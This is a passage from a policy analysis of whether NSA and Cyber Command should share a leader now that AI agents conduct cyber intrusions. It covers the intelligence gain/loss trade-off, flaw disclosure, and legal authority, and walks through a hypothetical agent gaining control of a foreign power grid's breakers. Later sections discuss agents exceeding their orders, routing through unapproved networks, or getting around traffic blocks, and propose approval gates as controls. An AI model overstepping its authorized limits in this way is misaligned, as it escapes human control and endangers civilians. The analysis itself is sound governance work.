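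By the end of 2026, agents can probably do more than the April result showed. Anthropic has since produced Mythos 5, and Defense One reported in August that OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar abilities. Agents have also gone beyond simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Sutton cited Google's February 2026 finding that foreign hackers were using its Gemini models at every stage of an operation, although hackers can use AI at every stage without handing each stage over to it.

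Intruders are also moving faster. In October, Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how long intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to others. This took hours in 2018, when he became NSA director, and an average of 29 minutes in 2025. He credited AI with much of the change, but the figures cover all intruders, many of whom had simply become better at using stolen passwords.

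On this evidence, an agent can do most of the work of an intrusion, and sometimes all of it on an undefended practice network. There is no public figure for how often an agent succeeds against a closely watched foreign government network, the kind NSA was reportedly testing Mythos on.

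## Whether AI sharpens the conflict between spying and attacking

Supporters and critics of the dual-hat disagree about who should decide whether an attack is worth the loss of intelligence it would cause. If an AI agent can replace a lost foothold in a network within days, losing one matters less. But AI helps software makers and rival governments find the flaws that NSA's footholds depend on. It also gives NSA and Cyber Command something new to compete for.

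### A rule for the gain/loss choice

In its simplest form, the rule is to attack when the value of the effect exceeds the expected loss of intelligence. That loss is:

*chance of losing the access × its monthly intelligence value × months lost × number of accesses that share the exposed tool*

The months lost equal the time the access would have lasted or the time NSA would need to replace it, whichever is shorter. If the target plans to scrap the server in two months, NSA loses at most two months of reading by attacking, however hard it is to find another way in. The last term matters because defenders who capture one tool can use it to find every foothold that relies on it.

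The numbers below are invented. In each case the effect is worth 60, the chance of losing an access is 0.8, and each access is worth 10 a month.

| Case | Months lost | Accesses sharing the tool | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA would need a year to replace the access | 12 | 1 | 96 | Hold |
| AI replaces the access in a month | 1 | 1 | 8 | Attack |
| AI replaces each access in a month, but ten share the tool | 1 | 10 | 80 | Hold |

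Attacking makes more sense when access to an adversary's networks is easy to replace, but the conflict with spying returns when accesses share tools, because one attack can expose them all. If replacement takes a month, attacking is the better choice when it would expose seven accesses (a loss of 56), and continuing to spy is better when it would expose eight (a loss of 64).

Nobody can measure intelligence this precisely, but the rule does show which estimates matter most. One is the replacement time, for which there is little evidence. In July 2026, NSA reunited the people who build its hacking tools with the people who use them, under the old name Tailored Access Operations. According to *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026), former staff expect this to speed up break-ins, especially with AI. That is a hope about a new structure, and no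 public test shows how quickly an AI agent can get back into a closely watched government network. For such targets, the twelve-month row may still be right.

The other is how many accesses share a tool. AI could lower this number too, if agents wrote different software for each access, so that a defender who captured one sample learned little about the rest. But ten different tools may still rely on the same flaw, and a single patch would then keep all ten out of any machine they had not yet entered. An attack with stolen passwords, like the one on Islamic State's media network in 2016, puts fewer other accesses at risk.

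### The third choice: telling the maker

The government can also tell the software's maker about a flaw so the maker can patch it. Foreign armies and American hospitals often run the same products, so a flaw that lets NSA into one may let a foreign spy into the other. A patch protects the hospital but removes a way in for both NSA and Cyber Command.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make this choice for the zero-days it learns about. The process began in 2010 and stayed secret until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying that NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL software that encrypts much web traffic. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that in the first years only NSA reviewed the flaws it knew about, and it did so internally.

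The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, who have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If they cannot agree, they vote. If they vote to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If they vote to keep it secret, the board reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

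The review board's members include NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. NSA also runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House releases vulnerability equities policy and processes*. The current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosing a flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. But the charter has large exceptions. Agencies can skip the review for flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign partner under a similar understanding, though they must still report them to the board's chair.

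The public record of results is one page long. In that page, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including 10 that it had reviewed in earlier years and voted at least once to keep secret. The law also calls for the number of disclosed flaws that makers are known to have fixed, but the office said the intelligence agencies do not collect it. The appendix omits how many flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot check the government's older claim to disclose more than 90 percent.

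### What a split would change in the votes

The same argument occurs within NSA because it both breaks into systems and protects them. Dukes, who represented NSA in the process for deciding which flaws to disclose, told FCW (2016) that the agency's defensive and spying sides tried to agree, and that Rogers decided when they could not. Rogers also led Cyber Command, so he might have wanted to use a flaw in an attack.

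A split would leave that internal decision with NSA's director, but someone else would be responsible for attacks and would set Cyber Command's position. Suppose NSA finds a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and a foreign army use. A separate director might favor disclosure, because NSA can get the army's traffic another way, while the commander wants to keep the flaw for a planned operation. Under the dual-hat, one officer can settle the matter before the board meets, so the other agencies hear the two organizations agree and don't hear the disagreement that two leaders would bring.

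The number of votes would stay the same, and the result often would too. NSA's spies need flaws as much as Cyber Command's operators do, so two leaders would often both vote to keep one secret. Both would also still work for the defense secretary, who could tell them to vote the same way. An aide to Sen. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who published the 2023 figures, told Zetter that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous or how many involve "offensive agencies outvoting defensive agencies". Without those counts, it is impossible to know how many results an independent vote would change.

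### What EternalBlue cost

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that NSA had used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect 200,000 organizations in 150 countries, according to Matishak.

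The agency's gains from those years are secret, so outsiders can see only the harm. Even so, the case shows that the gain/loss rule leaves out harm to everyone else who runs the software, because it counts only what NSA stops learning. Disclosure also has limits, since many organizations had not installed a fix that had been available for two months before WannaCry. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of weeks to install it, which would have helped a great deal, though it probably would not have protected everyone.

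Fortune (2016) reported on an essay in which Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two security specialists who had worked for intelligence agencies, argued that the disclosure process puts the United States at a disadvantage against its adversaries. Their argument is strongest for flaws that only NSA is likely to find, since patching those mostly protects foreign targets, and weakest for flaws that a rival will soon find anyway.

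Splitting the two jobs might not have changed the outcome, because NSA was using EternalBlue for its own work and a director with no military command could have kept it for just as long.

### When everyone can find the same flaws

Until recently, a rival may have been unlikely to find a flaw that NSA was keeping. Zetter cites a 2017 study by the research organization RAND of one set of flaws that a seller had offered the US government. They generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new version of the software happened to remove them.

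AI has made it faster to find software flaws. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before researchers noticed it. In 2025, an AI system from the company AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received catalog numbers that year, according to the company's account in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of research on AI and software flaws, concluded that AI agents can find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. For one system, independent firms confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

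Rivals have much of this ability too. The same survey describes GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run privately. In a test on web browser flaws, it built working attacks at close to the rate of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. Kimi K3, another downloadable Chinese model, scored well below the frontier in British and American government tests, but a researcher had already used it to find new flaws, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack tool that it believed attackers had built with AI. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it on a large scale.

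Some evidence points the other way. In the first half of 2026, AI-found flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited than others, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. This is reassuring about the flaws that defenders find and report, but it cannot show how often a foreign service finds a flaw and keeps it secret, which is what NSA needs to know.

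#### Finding is faster than fixing

Patching has not kept up with the discovery of flaws by AI. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were serious, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. By May 22 the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, about forty times as many flaws as the government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. It knew of only 97 patches, or 6 percent of the flaws it had reported, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

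The security writer Bruce Schneier found the gap suspicious, calling the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Timing probably explains part of the gap. Software makers by convention get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and Anthropic had announced the model only in April. Limited staff time may explain the rest. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* that the scarce resource is now the time of the people who maintain software, who must review each report and release each fix.

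Large companies also vary in how easily they keep up with the flaws AI finds. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single Firefox update, The CyberWire reported. Microsoft had more trouble. In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint collaboration software, and a manager described engineers in "a mad dash" to catch up, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished.

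For the NSA, this probably means that flaws will disappear quickly from well-funded products that update themselves and last much longer in old or neglected ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green expects AI to shrink the overall supply of flaws that governments can use (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). He may be right in the long run, but in 2026 the backlog of unpatched flaws was growing.

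#### Effects on the choice

A flaw that will soon be patched is worth less to a spy. Suppose the access in the first invented case would have lasted only three months because the maker was about to fix the flaw. The expected loss would fall from 96 to 24, and the rule would favor attack even if NSA could never replace the access. AI can therefore favor attack by making accesses shorter-lived as well as easier to replace.

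AI can also favor telling the maker about a flaw. Suppose keeping a flaw for a year is worth 120 to NSA, and a rival's use of it against American networks would cause 400 in harm, again in invented units. If the chance that a rival finds it that year is 10 percent, the expected harm is 40, and keeping it looks reasonable. If AI raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected harm is 200, and the government should tell the maker.

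The equities process may be too slow for the number of flaws AI can find. Its deadlines and votes suit a few dozen flaws a year, but an agency running a frontier model could submit hundreds in a week. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, and Daniel (2026) argue that the expected surge in flaws requires changes to how the government decides which ones to keep. The White House can change the policy without Congress, since only the reporting duty is in law. Healey told Zetter that the Trump administration might reverse the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless there was a reason to disclose it. That would give NSA and Cyber Command more flaws to share between them, though each is likely to be useful for less time.

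Other parts of the government are pushing for faster patching. A June 2026 executive order proposed a federal clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, checking and patching of software, according to *Defending cyberspace rethinking cybersecurity production in the frontier era* (Internet Governance Project, 2026). By August the government was promoting such a program, called Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the program's promises overblown but expected it to help organizations decide what to fix first. If it works, some of the flaws it helps to fix will be ones that the NSA is using.

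### Competing for computing power and models

The shortage of new chips that reportedly helped NSA keep Mythos could also make the agency compete with Cyber Command for computing power. The same chips could search foreign software for flaws, test American military networks, sort intercepted messages or prepare Cyber Command's operations.

Computing power also affects the gain/loss rule. The third case in the table assumed that agents could rebuild all ten lost accesses at the same time. If NSA has only enough computing power to rebuild them one after another, the first is lost for one month, the second for two and the last for ten, a total of 55 months. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 10 × 55, or 440, instead of 80. A shortage of chips can therefore make a replaceable loss severe, and Cyber Command makes NSA's losses worse if it is using the chips for its own targets.

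Access to models could cause the same kind of friction if Cyber Command's teams do not share NSA's exemption for Mythos. They probably have other models to use, because a Pentagon official said in August that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But if one model were much better than the rest at breaking into a particular kind of system, the organization without it would have to ask the other for help.

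A shared leader could settle these disputes quickly, but the two organizations' separate budgets would keep that officer from simply handing NSA's chips to Cyber Command. Chips are easier to share than accesses, because using a chip does not destroy it. Two leaders could agree on a schedule and keep to it in ordinary weeks, but in a crisis both would want all the capacity at once. No public account describes such a dispute, so this is a forecast.

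### What AI adds to the case for each side

The best argument for a single leader is that AI shortens the time in which a decision is useful. If NSA expects a flaw to last three months, a three-week dispute between two headquarters uses up almost a quarter of that time. A good decision also depends on details that change from week to week, such as which accesses rely on the same flaw, how close the maker is to fixing it and how much computing power is free to rebuild what an attack destroys. A shared leader can see all these details at once.

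The best argument for two leaders is that AI makes the choice between holding and attacking depend on an estimate that is easy to get wrong, which is how long it would take to replace lost access. Changing that time from twelve months to one changed the result in the table from "hold" to "attack", and nobody can check the estimate until the access is gone. An officer who wants to attack has a reason to believe the optimistic number, while a separate NSA director has a reason to question it because the NSA would bear the loss.

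AI also strengthens the case for a split. If Cyber Command's own AI agents can find flaws and gain accesses, the command will need to borrow fewer of both from NSA. It would then have fewer gain/loss conflicts with the agency and could more easily meet Congress's condition that it obtain its own tools. But two sets of agents would be working in the same foreign networks, where a mistake by one could expose the other's foothold, so their operations would need to be deconflicted quickly. A joint staff could do this under two leaders, as long as each organization was willing to reveal where its agents were.

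The conflict between spying and attacking is therefore likely to ease for ordinary targets, where agents can quickly replace a lost access and NSA loses little. It will probably stay sharp for well-defended targets, where replacing an access may take a year and the same flaw may support many other accesses. The choice of leader matters most for these well-defended targets, and AI strengthens both the dual-hat supporters' argument about speed and the critics' argument about bias.

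## Who authorizes an operation that an AI agent carries out

Someone needs the legal power to order an attack before anyone can weigh it against the intelligence it would lose. US law assigns that power based more on an operation's purpose and the organization running it than on what happens on the target machine. That was workable when a human operator had to stop and ask before switching from spying to attacking. An AI agent can make that switch in seconds with a password it already has, unless its orders or software prevent it.

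### Three sources of authority

When NSA enters a foreign network to collect intelligence, it acts under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. The order gives NSA's director standing authority over signals intelligence, so the president does not approve each target. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government generally needs a special court's approval to spy on people inside the United States or to target Americans abroad. An operation against a foreign power company with foreign staff and servers usually falls outside FISA, so no judge reviews it.

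Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, governs military operations in cyberspace. Congress told the defense secretary to conduct them "when appropriately authorized" but did not name the official who must authorize an ordinary one. The president or the defense secretary must authorize clandestine operations, which the government means to keep hidden, and each must serve a listed purpose. Such an operation can form part of a military plan that either official has approved or ordered, deter or defend against attacks on the United States or the Pentagon's systems, or support the military's information work. Congress also affirmed that the military may operate where no fighting is under way, including for "preparation of the environment".

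Covert action has the heaviest requirements. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to find that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide before the finding is written, but must put it in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that participates significantly, and it cannot approve an action that has already happened.

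Two exceptions to this law cover most of the work at Fort Meade: one for activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and one for traditional military activities, which has covered clandestine military cyber operations since 2018. The statutes would require a presidential finding for a secret blackout at a foreign power company if the CIA caused it, but only the defense secretary's approval if Cyber Command did.

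Lawyers have criticized this way of sorting operations. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024), published at Georgetown's law school, calls the choice between "traditional military activity" and "intelligence collection" outdated, because the two are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, wrote that the rules for military cyber operations remained open to "numerous interpretations" even after Congress amended them. But officials still have to pick a category, because it determines whose approval they need.

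### From PPD-20 to NSPM-13

Statutes determine who may approve an operation, and that person must first consult whoever presidential directives require. The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* treats approval and consultation rules as separate kinds, and the consultation rules have changed more often.

In October 2012 Obama signed a secret directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, known as PPD-20, which Snowden later leaked in full. It left existing procedures almost unchanged for collection, on the grounds that the government already had "effective processes" for it. Most of its rules concerned effects operations, which agencies had to coordinate with other parts of the government, including the State Department. Officials had to consider intelligence gain/loss, the risk of retaliation and the effect on foreign relations. They also needed the consent of any country where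 they expected effects, except for military actions the president had approved, self-defense and cases the president exempted.

The president had to specifically approve any cyber operation, including collection, that the head of the agency conducting it judged reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy and serious economic impact. In an emergency, the defense secretary could act without waiting for the president's approval, but only with limited, nonlethal measures to stop an imminent threat or an attack in progress.

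Critics thought that the consultations under PPD-20 delayed operations unnecessarily, while defenders considered them an important way to account for all of an attack's possible repercussions. Both sides could cite the 2016 campaign against Islamic State, which took place under the directive. Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). In 2019 a senior White House cybersecurity official said the new policy "gives more authority to the people who need to actually make those decisions", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*.

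NSPM-13 is still classified, and descriptions differ on who receives authority under it. The Pentagon's general counsel said it lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. The Congressional Research Service wrote that it reportedly gives more authority to Cyber Command's commander. Both can be true if the secretary may pass the power to the commander. A dual-hatted commander, who also controls NSA's accesses, could then approve some of the attacks that use them. If the secretary must keep the power, the commander can only propose those attacks.

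The Biden administration reviewed National Security Policy Memorandum 13, which had allowed the Pentagon and Cyber Command to start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Rep. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, urged Biden to keep the memorandum unchanged, arguing that its "speed and agility" helped deter adversaries (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*). The memorandum survived in some form, because the second Trump administration planned to re-examine it. Four anonymous people told Nextgov/FCW that this would be part of carrying out a new cyber strategy, and one of them described a wish to "take off the kid gloves" at agencies that already had legal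 authority to hack (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, 2025).

The strategy came out on March 6, 2026, with six pillars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The first concerns shaping adversaries' behavior. Defense One (2026) reported that Rep. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that the strategy lacked "even the most basic blueprint". His complaint is fair on approvals, because a strategy of this kind sets aims and does not reassign the power to approve an operation. No public document shows whether the review of NSPM-13 has changed who holds that power.

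### A power company, step by step

Suppose the United States fears a war with a foreign government and wants to understand that country's largest power company. NSA launches an AI agent to get into the company's network. After the agent has spent several weeks reading the engineers' mail, mapping the control system and obtaining a password that lets it open circuit breakers, someone orders it to cut the power.

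The table lists the authority at each stage. No statute prescribes the wording of an agent's orders, so the last column is an inference from the limits on each authority.

| What the agent does | Legal authority | Who decides | What its orders must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the network to collect | Executive Order 12333 | NSA's director, or a manager acting for the director | The target network and the information wanted; a ban on changes except those that hide the intrusion; an instruction to stop if it reaches a computer in the United States or Americans' data |
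| Maps the control system | The same order, or section 394 if this is military preparation | NSA's director, or Cyber Command's commander under an approved military order | What to record; a ban on testing any control |
| Gains the means to switch equipment off | Section 394 | The president or defense secretary, or an officer using power they have delegated | The military purpose; the equipment concerned; a ban on using the means; who can lift the ban, and when the permission expires |
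| Switches the equipment off | Section 394 | The president, or the defense secretary if the president has delegated the decision | Which breakers, when and for how long; which hospitals and other services to spare; who can call it off; what to do if contact fails |

The law treats entering the network and mapping it similarly. PPD-20 counted gathering "information that can be used for future operations" as collection, so NSA could study the breakers without calling it an attack. Experimenting is different, because an agent that switches a relay to learn what it controls would cause an effect, even if the change lasted only a second. An experienced operator would probably not try this on a live power grid, but an agent's orders should explicitly forbid it.

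The moment when the agent gains the means to cause a blackout is harder to classify. PPD-20 defined effects operations as those intended to "enable or produce" an effect. Under that definition, stealing the password to open breakers later needed approval as an effects operation, while stealing it to read the control system's logs was collection. The only difference was what the people in charge intended, and the agent's technical record would look the same in both cases.

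Trump's August 2026 memorandum on private companies and cybercrime uses a newer definition, which counts an activity as an effects operation if it "results in" manipulation, disruption or destruction, and drops the word "enable". If the military's current rules use similar wording, an agent could arguably hold the means to cause a blackout for months before anyone had to approve an effects operation. But the memorandum does not govern Cyber Command, and NSPM-13's definitions are secret.

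A blackout could kill people and damage an economy, so under PPD-20 the president would have had to approve it. The current limits on delegation are also secret, but a president would be expected to keep the authority to approve a blackout that might reach hospitals. Pentagon policy applies the basic principles of the law of war to cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service, so planners would have to consider the civilians who use the electricity.

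If NSA instead gains the means on its own initiative, without a military order, the exception for military activities would not cover the operation. The exception for collection would not either, because the operation's primary purpose would no longer be to acquire intelligence. It would probably need a presidential finding. A finding cannot approve a covert action after the fact, so if an agent exceeded its orders, the president might have no way to make its action lawful.

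### The handover under one leader and under two

Under the dual-hat, the agent first works for Rudd as director of NSA. When Cyber Command's planners want the means to cause a blackout, they ask for NSA's access, and if the two staffs disagree, Rudd decides. From then on, the agent or its replacement works for Rudd as commander of Cyber Command. The handover comes between mapping the control system and gaining the ability to switch it off, and all of this can happen at Fort Meade.

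NSA's managers and the lawyers on both staffs would presumably know about the change. Whether anyone outside NSA and Cyber Command knows depends on what the defense secretary has already signed. If the operation needs new approval, the secretary receives a request describing the target and the plan. If it falls under a plan or delegation from months earlier, the secretary may hear about it only later. Other agencies might learn of it through deconfliction. PPD-20 directed agencies to use existing processes for deconfliction, including a 2007 agreement among the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. It is not publicly known how much of that consultation NSPM-13 kept.

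In a war, another commander would also be involved, whether or not one officer led both the NSA and Cyber Command. Haugh told senators that Cyber Command leads global cyber operations but supports another commander when an operation belongs to that commander's region. The request to cut the power would probably come from the general or admiral running the war, who would care about the timing of the blackout and know little about the access that made it possible.

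With separate leaders, the agent still starts under the NSA's director. Cyber Command's commander must ask the director for access, and if the director refuses, the dispute goes to the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The request leaves a record, and at least one senior person who is not responsible for the attack learns of the handover before it happens. A split therefore adds an independent person at the handover but not at the later order to cut the power, which would go from the president or the defense secretary to Cyber Command, as under the dual-hat.

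NSA could give Cyber Command the password and map for a network, and the command could start a new agent with its own orders. Someone would have to write those orders, and a lawyer could naturally check them at that point. NSA could instead hand over the running agent, with its notes and its knowledge of the network. That would be faster and would preserve more of what the agent had learned, but the agent would be carrying out an attack under instructions written for spying and then amended. It might also hold NSA intelligence that the attack does not require. Two separate organizations would have more reason to insist on a new agent, since each would want to protect its own data, but one leader could order the same rule.

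### Would a split force a human decision?

An advocate of a split could claim that having two leaders would guarantee a human decision at the handover between NSA and Cyber Command. The claim holds when Cyber Command needs something that NSA controls and no agreement between them covers the case, because a person at NSA then has to answer the request.

If the NSA and Cyber Command had separate leaders, the two could agree in advance that the NSA's access to certain networks would pass to Cyber Command in a crisis. Software could then make the transfer as soon as the crisis began. Both leaders would have reason to sign such an agreement, because the main objection to separating the jobs is that handovers would be slow. But the NSA director would be approving the transfer months before the crisis for a class of targets, without reviewing the specific one, such as a power company.

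Cyber Command could also run the whole operation itself. Section 394 lets the military prepare foreign networks, so the command's own agent could enter the company, map its network and gain the means to carry out the operation, under military orders from the start. NSA's director would find out through deconfliction, if at all, and could object but would have nothing to withhold. As AI agents get better at breaking in, Cyber Command will be able to do this more often, which will weaken any safeguard that depends on the command having to borrow from NSA.

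Supporters of the dual-hat can correctly reply that the law already requires a human decision. A clandestine military cyber operation needs authorization from the president or the defense secretary, and a covert action needs a finding. But section 394 does not specify when the authorization must come or how much one authorization can cover. It extends to "associated preparatory actions" and to plans approved in anticipation of hostilities. A defense secretary could approve a plan in January under which an agent enters the company's network in March, gains control of its breakers in April and waits. This would comply with the statute even though nobody had to decide anything in April.

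The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not fill the gap, because the 2023 version exempts cyber tools. Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's AI chief, promised never to use a "human-out-of-the-loop tool," but that promise does not specify at what point in an operation a person must give approval. A person could approve only the first break-in, or only the final order to cut the power, and still be in the loop.

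The president could solve this more directly with a directive than by changing who leads the two organizations. The directive could require a named official to approve each change from collecting intelligence to producing effects, for each target, shortly before it happens. NSA and Cyber Command would also have to build their systems so that an agent could not send commands to equipment until the approval arrived. The rule would work with one leader or two, and it would also cover operations that Cyber Command runs alone.

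The choice of leader would still affect how independent the approval was. Under the dual-hat, the obvious official at Fort Meade to approve an operation is the officer who wants the access for both spying and attack. An independent decision would have to come from someone outside, such as a civilian in the defense secretary's office, who would know less about the network. A split would have the advantage of a separate NSA director who knew the network and would bear the loss if the attack exposed the access. But that director would mainly want to protect the source, and nothing in the job would require the director to represent the people who might lose power.

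### Approving a plan that the agent has yet to make

Planners of a conventional intrusion can tell the approving official roughly which machines their operators will pass through, which tools they will use and the order of the steps. An AI agent chooses many of these as it goes. If the official approves a detailed sequence, the agent will either depart from it when something fails or be no more useful than a script. The official can instead approve limits in advance on where the agent may go, what it may do there, how long it may continue and when it should stop and ask.

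The consequences of an operation often depend on the route to the target. Suppose the agent cannot get from the company's office network to its control system, but finds a maintenance contractor with access. The contractor is in an allied country and also looks after equipment at several hospitals. An agent instructed only to reach the breakers would have a good reason to go through the contractor. Human planners would probably have noticed that choice and referred it to their superiors. In 2016 a similar question, whether to warn the allies whose territory held Islamic State's servers, went up to Obama's senior officials. PPD-20 also required reasonable efforts to identify the owners and locations of the systems involved before an effects operation. An agent that selects its own route can settle such a question without anyone having considered it.

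Limits can deal with the foreseeable cases. The agent's orders could restrict it to machines that belong to the power company, or to machines in that country, and require it to stop when it has no permitted route left. Each limit makes the agent less likely to succeed, so operators will want to relax them. The approving official therefore needs to know how strict the limits are and how reliably the agent follows them. Written instructions alone are weak protection, since an agent can misunderstand them. Sending its traffic through a system that blocks forbidden destinations protects better, if the agent cannot get around the block.

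The law on covert action offers a possible model for the point at which an agent should stop and ask. When an approved action changes significantly, the president must notify the intelligence committees again. To judge whether a new undertaking is significant, the president must consider, among other things, whether it:

- involves a significant risk of loss of life
- requires an expansion of existing authorities
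- creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it became public.

Congress wrote this list to determine when it must be notified, and section 394 has no equivalent for military operations. But the list would also work well as orders for an agent. In the power company case, the contractor's network would meet at least two of the conditions, the danger to hospital patients and the danger to relations with the ally. To recognize that, the agent would have to know who owns the network and what it does. It should be under orders to ask when it is unsure.

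Requiring too many approvals would bring back the delay that agents are supposed to remove. Suppose Cyber Command runs 200 agents a day and each needs five approvals, about the number of points at which people stepped in during the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic described. If each approval takes ten minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The command could staff those shifts, but it could not easily bring 1,000 decisions a day to the defense secretary, so most would go to junior staff or be covered by approvals for whole classes of target.

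PPD-20 already encouraged officials to approve operations by class, through policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with the same "operational and risk parameters". That is sensible when the later proposals are alike. But two agent operations can begin with identical orders and end up in different networks, so officials can predict less from the orders than they used to. It would be better to define classes by the worst thing the agent is technically able to do. An agent that can only read an office mail server could then have general approval, while a senior official would have to approve each operation by an agent that can reach a circuit breaker.

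Officials have not published a policy of this kind. In April 2026 Sutton, the Pentagon's Principal Cyber Advisor, told the House that the department wanted to integrate frontier AI "urgently, yet with the appropriate safeguards", but did not describe the safeguards or say who would approve an agent's steps. Classified rules may do so, and if they do, they would probably affect the power company case more than the published statutes.

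### Private companies under the August 2026 memorandum

On August 12, 2026, Trump created a route to offensive operations that goes through neither NSA nor Cyber Command. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a program in which vetted American companies help the government hack foreign criminal groups. Two executive directors run the program, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The accompanying *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, also from the White House, justifies the program by citing the $20.8 billion that Americans reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

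Companies in the program may take part in surveillance operations, which include gathering information for a later attack, and in effects operations, which carry out attacks. The directors must review every proposed operation, and no one may act without their written approval. They may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company that finds its operation has accidentally reached an American's system must stop and report it at once.

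These rules exclude the power company because it is not a criminal group and cutting off its customers could injure people. But an agent could still end up inside the company's network if it were sent after a ransomware gang that had broken in and was using one of the servers to attack American businesses. Shutting down the wrong machine there could affect the electricity supply.

The memorandum's exclusion of foreign governments covers only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless there is "clear intelligence" to the contrary. A gang that takes some orders from a foreign intelligence service could therefore be a legitimate target. In CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding overstate the exclusion when they write that the memorandum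 "expressly forbids going after state-associated groups". They argue persuasively, however, that sorting such groups could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have passed. The presumption shortens that work but raises the risk of hitting a foreign state's hackers by mistake.

The legal basis is also unsettled. The Justice and Homeland Security departments have no Title 10 authority, as Shah and Harding pointed out, although parts of both have Title 50 authority. The memorandum describes the operations as part of federal law enforcement's work, probably to fit two legal exceptions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) traces the wording to an exception in the federal computer crime statute for investigative and intelligence agencies. The covert-action law also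 exempts "traditional law enforcement activities". It is debatable whether secretly destroying a gang's servers abroad is traditional for law enforcement, since intelligence agencies have done more of this work.

It is unclear who will carry out the operations. Mayer Brown noted that the directors may approve those conducted "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that companies might only supply tools and propose targets while federal employees do the hacking. For an AI agent, the question is who launches it and whose computers it runs on. If a company's agent breaks into a server on a federal employee's instruction, the text leaves unclear whether the company or the employee conducted the operation.

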